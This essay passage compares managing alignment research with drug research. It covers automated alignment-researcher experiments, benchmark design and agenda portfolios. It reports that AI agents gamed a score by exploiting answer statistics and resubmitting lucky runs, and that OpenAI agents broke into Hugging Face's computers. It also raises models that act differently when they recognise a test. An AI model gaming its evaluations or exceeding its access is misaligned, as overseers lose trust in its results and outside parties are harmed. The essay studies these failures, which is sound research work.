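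AI assistance may help capabilities research more than alignment research. METR, an independent evaluator, found that Anthropic's scores on clearly defined tasks were improving at 1.9 times their historical rate, with an uncertainty range of 1.5 to 2.8. It judged that AI assistance probably explains most of the acceleration. The Rundown AI notes that this was not a controlled experiment and that the gains may not carry over to research with vaguer goals. Much of alignment research has such goals, and OpenAI says it cannot assume that alignment will keep pace.

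Two experiments at Anthropic tried automating alignment research directly. In the first, Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave nine Claude agents the problem of training a strong model using only the judgements of a weaker one. This is a small-scale version of people supervising AI systems smarter than themselves. The score was the "performance gap recovered":

PGR = (new accuracy − weak model's accuracy) / (best possible accuracy − weak model's accuracy)

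"Best possible" here means the accuracy the strong model reaches when trained on correct answers. If the weak model is right 60% of the time and the strong one could reach 80%, a PGR of 0.23 means 64.6% accuracy and a PGR of 0.97 means 79.4%. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning existing methods and reached 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, for about $18,000.

The gains transferred less well to problems further from the original one. They held on new data of the same kind. Of two methods tried on mathematics and coding problems, one worked on both and the other failed on coding. When the team tried a method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's real training system, the score rose by half a point, which was within the noise. Anthropic's *Automated alignment researchers* describes that method as the agents' most effective, but Wen and colleagues identify it as one that had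 scored 0.78, so the trial did not test the highest-scoring method. They suspect that they applied the method badly, but they also found that the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of the particular data and models the agents worked with.

The agents also gamed the score. On the mathematics problems, they noticed that the most common answer was often correct, and on the coding problems they worked out which model had written each solution and how often that model was right. They submitted repeated runs that differed only by chance and kept the ones that scored highest. Only a very strict limit on submissions stopped this. Automated drug screens similarly pick out compounds that interfere with the test.

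The second experiment, published in August 2026, guarded much better against this. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Yueh-Han, Wen and Kirchner had agents work on ten common failures, such as deception, flattery and leaking private information. For each failure, the agents tried to improve a model's scores on three to five benchmarks at once without making it less capable. A separate program scored the results, and the agents never saw the test questions.

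For each of the ten failures, the top method beat the untrained model on an additional benchmark that the agents did not know about. If the methods had been useless, with even odds each time, this would have happened about once in 1,000 tries. The gains also held on models up to 4.7 times larger and on almost all the conversations in a separate audit. When the agents optimised only one benchmark, the improvement did not generalise.

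This is the best evidence that searching against alignment tests can produce real improvements. The best methods also beat the ideas of 28 experienced researchers, but each researcher had at most eight hours and could not revise after seeing results. Luck also inflates the winning score for each failure somewhat, because that score is the best of about 150. If chance accounts for a tenth of the variance in scores, about a tenth of the winner's lead over the average method is luck.

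The models were small, mostly with 2 to 7 billion parameters, and the audit is itself an artificial test, so its results could agree with another test's because both share a flaw. For example, a model that recognised both as tests might do well on each and behave differently elsewhere, though such small models are probably less able to do this than the largest ones. Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026) calls measuring the success of alignment research "enormously challenging", even though researchers can measure many common failures.

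### Which causes of Eroom's law have a counterpart

Of the four causes that Scannell and colleagues proposed, the basic research–brute force bias has the closest counterpart in alignment research. Wen and colleagues' agents searched quickly for ways to raise a score that tracked the larger goal only loosely, as drug companies did when they screened compounds against isolated proteins. Wen and colleagues conclude that the main bottleneck is shifting from proposing and testing ideas to designing good tests. But brute force worked in both fields when the tests were good, and the search by Yueh-Han and colleagues' agents is closer to the replicon screen that led to the hepatitis C drug daclatasvir.

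The "basic research" half of the bias is harder to transfer. The recent shift in interpretability looks like a correction of it, because the teams now want evidence that understanding a model's parts helps with a real problem. But the hepatitis C replicon took more than a decade of basic work, and a team that funds only projects with a payoff within 18 months would not have built it. (Anthropic's team has kept some basic science on its list.)

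Spending on AI agents may be a counterpart to the drug industry's throwing money at research. The median OpenAI researcher's use of agents rose from over $600 a day in mid-August to $2,400 a day in October, at list prices. Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* finds a similar pace of growth. Usage and experiment counts are easy to report, and a laboratory that rewarded them could repeat AstraZeneca's mistake with volume targets. Still, rapid growth in spending isn't evidence of waste. In a survey of 101 people at OpenAI, the typical respondent would have given up 40% of their team's headcount for three months with the best agents. These figures cover AI research in general. Alignment is a much smaller field, and it is hard to argue that it already has plenty of money.

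Drug regulation has only a partial counterpart in alignment research, where no agency like the FDA approves methods one at a time. AI laboratories do restrict their own research, and they tighten the rules after accidents, as drug regulators did after thalidomide. OpenAI raised its safety standards after its agents broke into the computers of the AI company Hugging Face in July. In August it restricted work on its Astra model because of the model's possible hacking ability. Over the next week, the computing power used for the affected type of training on Astra-class models fell by 59%, and about 85% of the computing power they lost went to other models. At least at first, the restriction shifted more work than it stopped. It is too early to know whether laboratories ever loosen such rules.

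The lack of a regulator may also do harm. An alignment method that only improves a score can stay in use, as ineffective drugs did before 1962, because no outside body requires its developer to prove that it works.

The better-than-the-Beatles problem mostly has no counterpart in alignment research. Old drugs work as well as they ever did, while an alignment method that worked on older models may not work on a new one. Kutasov and colleagues found that Anthropic's safety training, which used almost entirely ordinary conversations, had been good enough for chatbots but not for models that act on their own with software tools. A new method also doesn't have to replace the old ones, because a laboratory can often use several together.

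The Beatles problem partly applies to alignment research, because the better existing methods score, the more tests it takes to show that a new one is better. At 5% significance and 80% power, showing that a method cuts misbehaviour from 22% to 11% takes about 175 test scenarios per model, while showing a cut from 1% to 0.5% takes about 4,700. A 27-fold increase in trial size would be prohibitively expensive for a drug company, but an alignment team can often run thousands of extra scenarios cheaply.

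### Fast experiments and no approval count

Alignment research's biggest advantage over drug research is the speed of its experiments. A drug takes about 14 years to develop, while Yueh-Han and colleagues' agents trained each model for about 30 minutes and finished a search within 48 hours. A manager who makes a bad choice can learn within days that it failed the next test, and try something else.

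Researchers can also run the controlled comparisons that the drug industry lacks. Li and colleagues trained two models that differed only in the text used at one stage of training. Laboratories can even experiment on management. Wen and colleagues gave each agent in a team of nine a different research direction and let another team choose freely. The free team soon settled on a few approaches, such as training a model on its own answers, while the directed team improved faster and scored higher.

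Each condition had only one team, so luck could explain some of that difference, and the later experiment did not confirm the benefit. Yueh-Han and colleagues started 30 searches from a human researcher's idea and let agents choose the direction in another 30. The two groups did about equally well, and giving five agents five different human ideas did not help either. These experiments were small and tested AI agents rather than departments of people, but they are more direct evidence about how to manage research than drug companies have collected in decades.

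The biggest disadvantage for alignment research is that it has no equivalent of a drug approval. A count of approved drugs is a crude measure, but it let Scannell and colleagues discover that the industry was in trouble. Nobody can meaningfully calculate new alignment methods per billion dollars, because there is no agreed point at which a method counts as having worked. If alignment research were becoming less efficient, managers might not notice, because test scores could keep rising.

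Faster experiments do not fix this, because their results are still proxies. Many alignment researchers care most about how a much more capable system would behave when it could get away with behaving badly. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), Anthropic's Evan Hubinger judged most current language models to be pretty well aligned but was still very worried about future ones. If that worry is sound, good results on today's models, like good drug results in mice, may not predict the outcome that matters. Evidence about which tests to trust also goes out of date, because each new model is a partly new subject, whereas human biology was the same in 2010 as in 1950.

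### Choosing among ten agendas

The calculation for a drug company picking the best of ten projects also applies to a laboratory that scores ten possible alignment research agendas and picks the best. If the correlation between scores and true value were 0.3, the top-scoring agenda would on average be only 0.46 standard deviations better than a typical one. Nobody has measured this correlation for alignment agendas.

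Sceptics argue against spending much effort on ranking because better meetings add no information. Better tests that raised the correlation to 0.5 would raise the gain to 0.77. To get the same gain with the old tests, the laboratory would need to choose from nearly 120 agendas of the same average quality instead of ten.

AI agents might be able to supply 120 agendas. Yueh-Han and colleagues' agents produced about 150 methods for each failure, at roughly $4 an hour per agent. Generating ideas may therefore be a better investment in alignment than it was in drug research, where every promising compound led to expensive trials. But many of the extra ideas would be variations on one another, and a larger search is more likely to find a method that exploits a flaw in the test.

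Weak tests are also an argument for spreading money, which is the part of portfolio management that its defenders can most easily justify here. A laboratory that funds its top three agendas instead of only the first gives up some expected quality, because the second and third have lower scores. How much it gives up depends on how good the tests are:

| Correlation between score and true value | Top agenda only | Average of the top three | Quality given up |
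|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.46 | 0.32 | 0.14 |
| 0.5 | 0.77 | 0.53 | 0.24 |
| 0.7 | 1.08 | 0.75 | 0.33 |

With poor tests, the laboratory gives up little because it never had much idea which agenda was best.

Spreading funding across independent projects protects a laboratory against total failure. For the drug industry this protection had limited value because it did not raise the average number of drugs. Alignment may be different, because the first method that works could matter far more than the second. Suppose a laboratory funds ten projects, each with a 20% chance of working. It can expect two successes on average, whether or not the projects are independent. But the chance of at least one success is 89% if they are independent, and 20% if they all depend on the same assumption and succeed or fail together.

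Real projects would fall somewhere between. Many alignment methods may depend on models behaving the same way in testing as in use. If the ten projects all share an assumption that has a 50% chance of holding, and each has a 40% chance of working if it holds, the laboratory can still expect two successes on average, but its chance of getting any can't exceed 50%. Adding more projects that depend on the same assumption would hardly raise that chance. By this reasoning, Anthropic's 2023 aim of covering easy and hard scenarios makes more sense than a ranked list would, provided that the projects depend on different assumptions.

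Defenders can also point to AstraZeneca, whose success rate rose after it dropped volume targets and demanded better evidence. Alignment managers could make the same kind of change and find out much sooner whether it had helped. Sceptics can accept this and still doubt that ranking methods help much, because AstraZeneca's reform changed the evidence its teams collected.

### Management measures that could improve the tests

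Scoring models, expert votes, valuation formulas and regular reviews re-rank the projects a laboratory already has. They can make decisions fairer and quicker, and stop an influential team from keeping its budget out of habit. Setting aside money for different kinds of agenda changes the mix of research, but neither this nor the ranking methods make tests more predictive.

Yueh-Han and colleagues used several measures that do, and a manager could require them of human teams as well:

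- Researchers improve several different benchmarks at once, and the score is the geometric mean of the improvements. A method that closes 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and nothing on a third scores zero, whereas an ordinary average would give it 53%.
- Someone outside the project keeps a further test secret and runs it only on finished methods.
- Researchers describe the method before they see any results and cannot rewrite the description afterwards.

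The last two also limit the influence of people who want their own project to continue, as Lilly's Chorus unit did by employing staff with no stake in a drug's success.

Deciding in advance when to stop trusting a test is harder. The main criticism in *Balancing rigor and utility* is that the DeepMind essay gives researchers no way to notice when a proxy task has stopped tracking the real goal. The essay recommends that researchers attack their own proxies but, according to the review, leaves open when, how and by whom this should be done. A manager could settle at least part of this by giving a separate team a budget and a date for the job, and by repeating the check for each new model.

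Laboratories could also measure how well their tests predict, which drug companies almost never can because they can't ethically give patients the compounds that failed. An alignment team can run its bad methods through a more demanding test along with its good ones. With 150 methods, an observed correlation of 0.5 between the quick test and the demanding one would have a margin of error from about 0.37 to 0.61. That is precise enough to identify and drop a useless test, but it wouldn't show how well either test predicts behavior in real use. To learn that, the laboratory would have to compare its old scores with how its models later behaved in real use, and repeat the comparison as the models changed.
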